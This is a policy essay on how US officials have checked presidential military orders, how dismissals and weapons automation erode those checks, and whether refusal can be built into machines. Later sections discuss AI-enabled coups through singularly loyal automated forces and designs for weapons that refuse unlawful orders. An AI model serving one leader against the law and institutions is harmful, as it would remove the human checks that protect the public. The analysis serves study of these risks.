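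Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, a civilian, testified that he had refused to strike two women and two Black officers from a promotion list because their service had been exemplary. The names came off the list anyway. Asked at a House hearing whether he had ordered it, Hegseth answered, "I know we removed those names," according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Fury*. The dispute concerned promotions, not a military operation, but it shows that one official's refusal achieves little when his superior can get the same thing done another way.

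The dismissed lawyers matter more for the screening of orders than most of the others who were dismissed. TRT World names two, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force and Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army. Each was his service's judge advocate general, its most senior uniformed lawyer. Such lawyers do much of their work before an order exists, so a president might never learn that a different lawyer would have objected.

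Executive Functions describes how Hegseth chose the successors through a process that gave him more control and reduced that of military lawyers. The new Army and Air Force judge advocates general broke with tradition by coming from the reserves instead of the career legal corps, and the Navy's is the first Marine to hold that job. The article assumes that all three share Hegseth's views about military lawyers. That is a reasonable guess given how he chose them, but reserve lawyers can be as independent as any others, and only the three appointees' legal opinions would show whether the assumption is right.

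In the most recent prominent case, the Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, in October 2026 and accused him of leaking classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). This case differs from the earlier ones because there is no public sign that he had questioned an order, and almost any administration would have removed him if the accusation is true.

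### What happened when officers questioned orders

The best-documented case is Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, who retired early after reportedly objecting to the boat strikes. TRT World describes tensions between him and Hegseth and notes that many reports said he had been pushed out. The strikes continued after he left, and by the end of September 2026 they had killed more than 200 people.

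Most public criticism has come from people who have left the military. In October 2025, Defense One quoted McPherson, a military legal expert, as saying that the administration's grounds for sending troops to Los Angeles were divorced from reality and rested on facts officials had found on Truth Social and in podcasts. In 2026, a group of former judge advocates writing for Just Security raised legal and moral concerns about the boat strikes and argued that commanders needed independent lawyers more than ever. The group's *Legal Foundations of Honorable Military Service*, also published by Just Security, offers guidance to senior officers whose orders seem to conflict with their oath.

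None of this criticism is known to have stopped an operation. The Supreme Court blocked the Guard deployment to Chicago, but a court can intervene only if someone sues in time, and no judge reviewed the order for the first boat strike before the military carried it out.

### The lawmakers' video

In November 2025, amid the Guard deployments and the boat strikes, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video addressed to service members. "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*.

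Kelly's statement was accurate but of limited use to service members, because the hard part is telling which orders are illegal. Ignorance of the basic rule was probably not the main problem. Defense One cites an August 2025 survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab, in which four out of five service members understood that the law required them to disobey illegal orders.

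Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR AT THE HIGHEST LEVEL" and wrote that the six were traitors who should be arrested and tried. Democracy Docket's *‘Horsefeathers!’* reports that he also expressed support for executing them. Hegseth called them the "Seditious Six", according to ABC News (2026), and suggested a court-martial or an administrative penalty for Kelly.

The Pentagon could pursue Kelly because he was the only one of the six who had served long enough to retire from active duty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* explains that the military can recall a retiree to duty and discipline him under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. On January 5, 2026, Hegseth censured Kelly for conduct unbecoming an officer and for harming good order and discipline. He also ordered a 45-day review that could have lowered Kelly's retired rank and, with it, his pension.

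Kelly sued a week later. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* describes a brief supporting him from 41 former military leaders, including former secretaries of the Army and Navy. On February 12, Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked the punishment while the case went on. The government relied on rulings that let the military restrict active-duty members' speech. Leon answered that no court had ever applied them to a retiree, much less one overseeing the military as a member of Congress. "This Court will not be the first to do so!" he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*.

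The government filed its notice of appeal on February 24. At a hearing on May 7, a Justice Department lawyer complained that Leon had stopped the military from taking even "modest" action over Kelly's speech, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the judges seemed to favor Kelly, but that Judge Pan said they would probably not decide which test applies to the speech of retired officers in general. The attempt to demote Kelly has failed so far, but no ruling on the appeal is known.

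The case does little to protect officers who might have to question an order. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Leon thought Hegseth might have had an argument if Kelly had been on active duty. A serving colonel who repeated Kelly's words in a video could not rely on the ruling. Even for retirees, the injunction is some protection but also a warning, because it came more than a month after the censure and few of them have a senator's means to fight the Pentagon in court.

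### The address of September 30, 2026

In September 2026, Hegseth told junior officers and enlisted leaders at Quantico, Virginia, that the military would cut 20 percent of its roughly 800 general and admiral positions. He announced a new command for autonomous systems in the same speech. Hegseth had ordered a 10 percent reduction in spring 2025 and now told the services to double it by January 1, 2027, according to the Associated Press report *Hegseth confirms cuts in State of the military forces address* (Toropin, Finley and Kinnard, 2026).

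News organizations disagreed about how much of this Hegseth had already done. NPR's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) reported him saying that he had reached 10 percent and was aiming for 20. CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* (2026) reported that he claimed to have already eliminated about one in five, through firings and cuts to positions. The AP and NPR accounts agree with each other and with the January deadline, so 20 percent is more likely a target than a result.

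Cutting a fifth of the 800 positions would remove about 160, several times the number of officers Trump and Hegseth are known to have dismissed. Most of the cut would therefore have to come from closing posts or leaving them empty when officers retire. Congress sets the number of these positions by law, but the administration can leave one vacant by not sending the Senate a nominee.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, saw possible merit in trimming a "very heavy top" but wanted to hear the reasons first. Kelly called the cuts a purge that would take a generation to repair. Who is right, and whether a smaller senior corps would be more obedient, depends mostly on how Hegseth chooses the 160. If the services closed redundant headquarters, legal and military advice would change little. If he chose officers by name, as he has with promotions, the cut could remove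 many of the people likely to object to an order. Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

### General Caine on "can we" and "should we"

General Dan Caine, who succeeded Brown as chairman, holds the position Milley held when he made his calls. In 2026 Caine described his role by distinguishing "can we" questions from "should we" questions. Maurer (2026) disputes this distinction in *Can We Do This?* and examines how much of the chairman's duty to give legal and strategic advice it leaves intact.

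After the quarrel over Milley, the distinction is obviously attractive. The chairman commands no forces, and the president decides whether to go to war. If the chairman limits his advice to what the forces can do, nobody can accuse him of running his own foreign policy.

But "can we" can ask whether the military is able to do something or whether the law allows it. The military may have enough aircraft to bomb a target that the law forbids it to bomb, so a chairman who answers only the practical question leaves out something the president needs to know. Caine has acknowledged the importance of independent legal advice, so he presumably considers the law his concern too. It is harder to see why the president's principal military adviser should leave "should we" entirely to others, when even Huntington expected officers to warn against a disastrous war. If Milley had answered only "can we"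 about the 2020 Afghanistan order, he would have left out half of his advice.

Critics of the generals fairly argue that an adviser who keeps asking "should we" after the president has decided is resisting, and that officers have sometimes presented a policy preference as a military judgment. A chairman ought to answer both questions before the president decides, and afterward should raise "should we" again only if something important has changed.

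The lawmakers' video also prompted the advice that an officer who receives an unlawful order should ask to retire. According to Raw Story's *'You should simply leave'*, citing CNN, Caine watched the video and asked his legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how an officer should respond to such an order. A former senior defense official objected, in remarks relayed by The Daily Beast, that an officer "has every right to say, 'This is wrong'" and shouldn't have to walk away quietly. The official has the better argument, because an officer who leaves without saying why gives the president no reason to reconsider and Congress nothing to investigate.

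### The administration's case and its critics

This history largely supports the best argument for the removals. If officers serve an elected president, he must be able to replace those he doesn't trust. He cannot correct a precaution like Schlesinger's while it stays secret, but he can dismiss an official he catches taking one. Firing a general in public is also far more accountable than the general's secret arrangement with his colleagues.

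Hegseth has made a similar argument, but mostly about culture. He defended the early firings by saying it was "nearly impossible to change a culture with the same people" who had created it or benefited from it, RTÉ reports. In September 2025 he gathered almost 800 generals, admirals and senior enlisted leaders at Quantico and told officers who disagreed with the administration's direction to resign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inside the Room for Trump and Hegseth’s Speeches to Top Military Brass*. He also named some retired generals as examples of what he was getting rid of, in a line quoted in Reader Supported News' *Hegseth Is Purging Military Leaders With Little Explanation*: "Out with the Chiarellis, the McKenzies and the Milleys." A year later he called the 20 percent cut "accountability and long overdue".

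Accountability normally means answering for specific conduct, and in most of these cases the administration has not named any. If Hegseth had shown that George or Brown deliberately delayed an order, the case for removing them on grounds of civilian control would be strong. When no reason is given, the remaining officers cannot tell whether their colleagues were removed for disobedience, unwelcome legal advice, or something else. Cautious officers will then avoid anything that might have been the reason, including giving the legal advice that the law expects of them.

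*When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, that leaders should be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. Earlier, at Quantico in 2025, Trump had joked that anyone who disliked his speech could leave the room, but "there goes your rank, there goes your future", according to the Daily Herald. The officers stayed almost completely silent. Their silence alone doesn't prove they were afraid, because Caine had privately told them to show no reaction, as they would at a State of the Union address, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth orders troops to watch his speech decrying a 'woke' military* (2025).

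Officials quoted by Reader Supported News also worried that the removals create the impression that there are pro-Trump and anti-Trump generals. That impression would hurt any later president too. A Democrat who took office in 2029 and believed Hegseth had picked the senior officers for loyalty would have a reason to dismiss them. Huntington's bargain between officers and politicians would be hard to restore after two rounds of dismissals.

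### Whether officials still screen orders in private

No public evidence shows a senior official in the second Trump administration doing what Schlesinger or Milley reportedly did, but this is weak evidence that none has, because earlier cases became public only after a delay. Schlesinger's instruction became public about a month after he gave it, Milley's nuclear meeting after eight months, and Esper's list of things to prevent after nearly two years. By then, the president each man had distrusted no longer had authority over him. An official who screened an order in the summer of 2026 would have good reason to keep quiet until at least 2029, when Trump's term ends.

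Less information is also reaching the public. NPR noted that by the end of September 2026 the Pentagon had not held a news briefing since May, even though it had handpicked the press corps. Officers who saw Sylvia dismissed over an alleged leak will probably be more careful about talking to reporters, whether or not Sylvia leaked anything.

Still, such screening has probably become rarer near the top. The secretary of defense has the strongest legal claim of any official to hold back an irregular order, and Hegseth has shown no wish to restrain Trump. Caine's public description of his job leaves less room for a precaution like Milley's. Officers below them could still ask a commander to confirm a strange order or spend a week longer than necessary on a plan, but fewer superiors would be willing to protect them if the White House found out.

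The removals could also encourage the few officers still inclined to resist to do so secretly, since open advice might end their careers. Holsey's departure, Driscoll's refusal and the retired lawyers' articles are publicly known because the people involved objected, left or had already left. These cases are not evidence of what other officers decided to do without telling anyone.

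## What automated execution removes from the check

Automation reduces the number of people who have to act on a president's orders, whereas dismissals change who receives them. In every episode since 1974, the president would have needed soldiers, pilots or launch crews to carry out his order. A senior official who objected had some power because those people normally took their orders from him or through him. With automated execution, software and machines carry out the order, and few or no people have to agree to act.

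With an automated force, a secretary of defense could still confirm that an order was genuine and argue against it, but would find it harder to delay the order because the president could more easily act without the secretary. The United States does not have such a force yet, but it is building parts of one under rules that mostly concern whether the weapons work as their commanders intend.

### The rules on human judgment

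The last published version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks would be a specific group, but every tank of a given model would not.

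The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries of defense must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

There is no agreed definition of "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. It also says that only policy keeps some weapons semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself, but its operator still decides whether to attack. A change of policy, perhaps with a software update, could remove that step.

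The bigger gap for presidential orders is that the directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements," which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The reviews therefore test whether a weapon does what its commander wants, and a drone that reliably carried out a reckless order would pass. Anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, but the directive has no procedure for questioning an order from above. It also covers only weapons, not software that passes orders along or drafts strike plans.

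On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The update was still pending on July 24, and there seems to be no public report of one since. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, so it is unclear whether or how the directive has changed.

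In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the reviews into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to stop an attack and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how a weapon chose its targets. Those records could show Congress what a machine had attacked and why, though not necessarily who had wanted the attack. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law, and noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office they rely on by two-thirds.

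In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a report on the Pentagon's use of AI. Officials had acknowledged that some weapons projects did not closely follow the department's own principles, as Eisner (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

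### Human control of nuclear decisions

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter, but their current status is uncertain. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's 2024 guidance on AI in national security repeated the promise. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex might. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty.

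The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

A ban of this kind addresses the fear that a machine might start a nuclear war. It does much less to guard against a dangerous president, because a president who orders a launch is the human making the decision. On a narrow reading, the Senate's words would even permit a system in which the president decided and machines did everything else. The older promise was better in this respect because it also covered carrying out the decision, the part that involves launch crews.

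### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's main organizational step is the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced at Quantico (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth said at an October event that each service would also set up a component under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

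A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the target for the Autonomous Warfare Command's initial capability. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command needs authorization from Congress. But under the memo, if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore start much of the work before Congress decides what the command may do.

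Whether the command would fight or only supply forces to others matters for the screening of orders. The Senate bill would have it train forces, develop doctrine and operate "through other combatant commands". The head of Central Command would then still receive any order to use drones in the Middle East and could ask questions about it. The memo mostly describes building and sustaining unmanned systems, which suggests the same role, although it also mentions delivering "persistent combat power". If the command ran its own operations, a single four-star officer would control a force that needed few other people, and the choice of that officer would be one of the most important appointments in the military.

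### Sending an order and carrying it out

Automation can replace the officials and watch officers who receive, confirm and relay an order, and it can replace the troops who carry it out. A military could automate either stage without the other. For example, software might deliver an authenticated order to a squadron of human pilots within seconds, or a general might telephone an order to the one operator of a drone swarm.

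Automating transmission mainly affects verification. Software can check a sender's identity more reliably than a tired officer can, but it is less likely to detect that something about an order is strange. The amateurish wording of the November 2020 order to withdraw from Afghanistan prompted Milley and Miller to ask questions. A chatbot could now write a flawless version in seconds, and a system that checked only the signature and format would pass that version straight to the commanders. A better system would also check whether the chairman had given his advice.

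Automating execution mainly affects the veto. Nobody below the president has a right to veto orders, but troops can legitimately refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Replacing troops with machines removes those refusals unless somebody builds an equivalent into the machines.

### The episodes with automated forces

In 1974, Schlesinger gave an instruction to hold any order that had bypassed him until he had seen it. This was a routing rule, which software can enforce very well. A command network could hold an order until the secretary had acknowledged it, regardless of what General George Brown or the commandant of the Marines thought of Nixon. But the network's administrators could also delete the rule, and the president could lawfully tell them to, because the statute lets him direct a different route. A rule in a network also leaves a record, so Nixon would have been more likely to find out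 about it. That would have made the arrangement more legitimate and also easier to cancel.

Automated troops would have reduced one of the risks Schlesinger feared and increased another. In 1974, a White House aide might have talked a sympathetic officer into helping, but a robotic unit that accepted only authenticated orders would not have acted on the aide's call. If Nixon himself had sent an authenticated order, however, the unit would have moved at once, with no officer at the barracks to question the order or check with the Pentagon.

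Esper had no such rule in June 2020. He relied on persuasion, and his arguments carried more weight because Trump needed him to bring in troops from hours away. With a stock of armed robots already near Washington, Trump would have needed only someone willing to activate them. Esper could still have advised Trump and dissented publicly, since neither depends on who carries out the order. His dissent might even have been more effective, because armed robots facing protesters would probably have alarmed the public more than paratroopers did.

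Automated forces would have removed both the delay and the soldiers' own reluctance. Soldiers might well have refused to shoot protesters in the legs, an idea Trump reportedly raised, but a machine would have fired unless its designers had given it a rule against it. This comparison is the most speculative of the set, because the Pentagon's plans for the new command concern cheap unmanned systems for war, and robots that could police a crowd are a different and harder technology.

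Milley's precaution in January 2021 depended on a watch officer remembering the meeting and deciding to call him if an order came in at night. An automated network could notify the chairman more reliably, because it would alert him every time, under every president, without relying on anyone's promise. The alert would inform him without holding up the order, and a chairman can't properly ask for more than that.

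Milley could not have improvised so easily with automated forces. He called officers into his office within hours of speaking to Pelosi, but changing a command network would have taken engineers and probably the approval of Miller, the acting defense secretary. People who think the meeting was improper will consider that difficulty an advantage. Automated execution would have made little difference to the nuclear orders Milley had in mind, as long as human crews still launched the missiles. But according to *Peril*, he asked about any attack, and drones could begin a conventional strike before the chairman had called anyone.

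Mattis's reported handling of the demand to kill Assad depended on the Pentagon's control over the president's options. Just Security notes that the technology company Scale AI has described AI agents that would plan and test courses of action for commanders. A White House with such software could draw up the strike Mattis had left out and ask him why it was missing. This would mostly be an improvement, because Mattis could still have objected but could not have quietly substituted another plan.

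### A model of how many people can stop an order

In a simple model, an order is more likely to be stopped when more people handle it. If any one of *n* people can stop the order, and each refuses independently with probability 0.2, the chance that somebody stops it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 67 percent for five people and 20 percent for one.

If there is an even chance that the president picked all five for loyalty and that none of them would ever refuse, the 67 percent falls by half, to about 34 percent.

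| People who can each stop the order | Chance of a stop if each refuses independently | Chance of a stop if there is an even chance that all are handpicked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 49% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

In this model, cutting five people to one lowers the chance that someone stops an order more than the risk of handpicking does, and the two together leave a 10 percent chance. Adding people is a poor remedy for handpicking, because even thousands of them could not raise the chance above 50 percent.

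The 0.2 is arbitrary, and the real figure would vary widely with the order. Most soldiers would probably refuse to murder a politician, while hardly any would refuse a routine strike that later proved to lack legal authority. It is also unrealistic to assume that each person decides independently. Officers who have all read the same Justice Department opinion will tend to comply together, and one general's open refusal may encourage others. In a large group, each person may expect somebody else to object.

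The least realistic assumption is that one refusal is enough. Nixon got around Richardson by finding another official. If a president can replace the official in each post once, with someone equally likely to refuse, a post blocks the order only when both people refuse, which has a probability of 0.04. Five such posts would stop the order about 18 percent of the time. The model leaves out the time that replacing people takes and the attention it attracts.

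The model also leaves out mistaken refusals. If each of five people had a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful and necessary order, about one such order in ten would fail. Adding people therefore increases obstruction of a good president as well as protection against a bad one.

Additional machines do not increase *n* the way additional soldiers do. A thousand drones running the same software would all respond to an order the same way, so together they count as at most one participant. If the software includes no grounds for refusing an order, they count as none.

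Some military work already needs fewer people. The Maven Smart System, a Pentagon AI program, helps staff find and identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Few of those 2,000 could have stopped a strike, so that number does not belong in the formula, but any of them might have noticed something wrong and told someone who could stop the strike.

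### How well one person can check a machine

When automation leaves one person to approve an attack, the result depends on how independently that person thinks. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

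Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practiced on five aircraft and then classified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After each answer they usually received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

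The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed that advice.

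The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. I would not read much into these figures, because the totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they apparently include people who had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

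The results for trained people are encouraging, with some reservations. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and were students rather than experienced officers. The two surveys were three years apart, and the study could not show that West Point's training caused the difference. It also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would fail to act when a machine gave no warning, the other common form of automation bias.

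An officer who approves real strikes would usually have a harder task. The cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, while an approver often sees the machine's recommended target first. Checking the legality of a military campaign also takes longer than the seconds the cadets needed to check a wing tip. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested, compared with 4.6 percent when it was not. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but every weapon that has passed the Pentagon's reviews will come with the same assurance. If commanders also tell staff to trust the software, a risk the study identifies, even a well-trained approver will have little reason to look closely.

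The experiment measured whether people correct a machine's factual mistakes, which is different from screening a president's order. An approver might catch every misidentified aircraft and still approve an unlawful attack on a correctly identified one. Training against automation bias is useful, but it doesn't give the approver information about why the president wants the attack, a lawyer to consult, or protection after refusing.

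### Singular loyalty

Without even that approver, the force would depend entirely on whoever commanded it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They begin from the fact that even dictators have always needed many other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can limit what a leader does by refusing to cooperate. Once AI systems can do those people's work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

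A head of state could use automated systems to build a workforce or military force with singular loyalty, meaning only that the systems follow the instructions of one leader rather than the law or any institution. The leader would not have to call the force his own, because machines that obey the chain of command will obey the person at the top of it. He might also have a respectable reason to deploy them quickly, such as a war or a rival's progress. He would not need to automate the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

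Schlesinger feared something similar from the Marines in 1974, but he could hope that other units would put the law before Nixon. If all the nearby units were machines that obeyed the president first, a defense secretary would have no such unit to send.

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority flows "to accomplish a lawful objective". A machine built to that definition would not serve a president who was pursuing an unlawful objective, so the memorandum does not require singular loyalty. But it does not specify who decides what is lawful. Lawyers who work for the president would decide first, and a court might never rule on the question. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.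 That is reasonable when a commander misuses a weapon, but much less useful when the order comes from the president.

Military systems in 2026 still need many people, which rules out a robotic coup in the near future. Crews launch, arm and repair drones, and operators choose the targets. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied it. The need for people is less reassuring about the check, because those who remain may not know enough to refuse. A technician who charges a drone's battery may never learn what it later attacked, whereas a pilot knows what he is about to bomb.

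A second objection is that the officials who screened orders worked far above the level the Pentagon is automating. Replacing pilots with drones does not abolish the secretary of defense or the chairman. I find this persuasive for verification and advice, which would continue much as before. But a secretary's objection also mattered because the president could not be sure the troops would obey without him. A president who doesn't have to worry about soldiers balking can replace his secretary at less risk.

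Human soldiers have a poor record of refusing. MacArthur's troops burned the veterans' camp in 1932, and National Guardsmen fired on students at Kent State in 1970. Skeptics can therefore argue that machines that always obey would change little, but the possibility of refusal can restrain a president even when refusals are rare. In 1974, Schlesinger didn't know what the Marines would do, and Nixon couldn't have known either.

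## Whether the check can be built into machines and procedures

If machines replace soldiers who might have balked at an order, designers could make the machines refuse it instead, or Congress could require more people to approve what the machines do. To compare these proposals, suppose a president orders armed ground robots and drones to surround the Capitol while Congress is meeting and to let nobody through without permission. He says insurrectionists are threatening the building.

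A president who says he is sending troops to the Capitol to protect Congress may be telling the truth. National Guard troops surrounded the Capitol for that purpose after the attack of January 6, 2021, and an order to do that could read almost exactly like an order to stop Congress from voting. A good check would allow the first order and block the second.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

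The most detailed design appears in Grimal and Pollard's 2021 paper, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders: Should Robots Refuse?* They imagine a future AI system, in a weapon or a headquarters, that examines each order in stages.

The system first authenticates the order. It then applies three tests from the law of war: whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Next it compares the order with treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. If the order fails a test, the system can refuse in three ways. In a "passive" refusal, it informs the person who gave the order and allows them to give a similar one. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order at once but still allows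 similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

This is much stricter than the American rule on manifestly unlawful orders, because the machine would also stop orders that broke national policy or seemed to come from revenge or fear. Grimal and Pollard think a machine could do this more easily than an officer because it has no job, reputation or family to lose. That is an advantage when officers who question orders may lose their careers.

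Grimal and Pollard's hardest test case is a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one authorizes a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. A machine beside the commander authenticates the order and checks whether the target is military and whether another weapon would achieve a similar result. If another weapon would, the machine stops the launch until more information arrives. If it finds no reason to refuse the order, the launch goes ahead. Grimal and Pollard would prefer to check the order higher up, perhaps in the president's nuclear briefcase, because once an order has gone to several places, one crew may refuse it while another fires.

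The scenario leaves out the problem that worried Schlesinger in 1974. Grimal and Pollard assume that safeguards already exist for a president who is temporarily insane, ill or blackmailed, and they concede that a system on the submarine would struggle to detect this. They also suggest that the machine might have to accept whatever harm to civilians the strategic level had authorized. But in the American system that authority belongs to the president, whose judgment is in doubt. The machine might therefore allow a launch ordered by an enraged president if he chose a military target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy.

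They also suggest that a machine could replace one of the two people who verify a launch order at every stage. The loss would outweigh the gain, because the same software would make the same mistake at every stage, while each person it replaced might have noticed something odd. Their machine can stop the use of force but cannot authorize it, so a military could add it as a third participant and keep both people.

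The order to surround the Capitol would probably pass most of these tests. It is authentic, and the law-of-war tests concern attacks, which robots standing around a building have not made. The order would then be compared with manuals and rules, many of which the Pentagon writes. Grimal and Pollard offer a partial answer to this. Discussing the George W. Bush administration's attempt to narrow the definition of torture, they argue that military doctrine may explain a treaty obligation but never weaken it. A designer could apply the same principle at home by ranking the Constitution and acts of Congress above a presidential order or a Justice Department opinion, though somebody would still have to decide what the Constitution and the statutes require.

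In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep a machine's legal instructions current. Their plan would register each AI system to one or more identifiable people or organizations. The system would carry a machine-readable legal document, and software would check each action against the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. Someone with the right authority could revoke the system's permission to act. The plan deals mostly with companies and liability, but it also covers defense.

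In the Capitol example, the main benefit would be faster compliance with court orders. If a judge blocked the deployment, the robots could stop within seconds, with no general deciding how quickly to comply. Registration would help less, because the officer it identified as responsible may only have passed on what the president wanted.

### What a machine could decide about the order

Some legal questions about the order have factual answers that software could find. Others depend on a judgment that Congress has left to the president, or on what he intends.

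| Question about the order | Could software settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did it come from the president? | Yes, if nobody has stolen his credentials |
| Has he issued the proclamation that the Insurrection Act requires? | Yes, because it is a public document |
| Has a court blocked the deployment? | Yes, if court orders reach the network |
| Are the robots keeping members of Congress out? | Usually, if they can identify the members |
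| Does an insurrection exist? | No, because the Act turns partly on what the president "considers" to be true |
| Does he want to protect Congress or stop it from voting? | No, unless he reveals it |

The question about insurrection is the most important. Software could confirm that the president had signed the proclamation and declared that he could not enforce the law through the courts. But a president who wants to besiege Congress will sign both papers, so this check would never stop him. If the software instead had to assess whether there was an insurrection, its programmers would have to set a threshold for how much violence counts as one, a decision that even judges might leave to the president.

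Grimal and Pollard leave such questions out by limiting their test to how a military fights, not whether it may fight. They describe two cases in which countries treated orders related to a deployment differently. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal. An American court would not let him argue this because it treated the deployment as a political question. He left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the same war. It held that he could rely on his freedom of conscience and ask for a different task.

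A machine built on the American rule would deploy to the Capitol without examining whether the deployment was lawful. The German rule would not transfer well to a machine, since it protects a person's conscience. Grimal and Pollard do not make human dignity a separate requirement in their test, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to program.

A better approach replaces the question of judgment with a question of fact, as the Markey-Lieu bill does for nuclear first use. Congress could prohibit autonomous units from keeping its members in or out of the Capitol unless the leaders of both chambers had requested a cordon. Software could check for that request, which would usually distinguish protection from a siege. The rule could fail if the leaders were in hiding or supported the president's plan. It would also cover only what its drafters foresaw, so a president could instead surround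 a hotel where the opposition was meeting.

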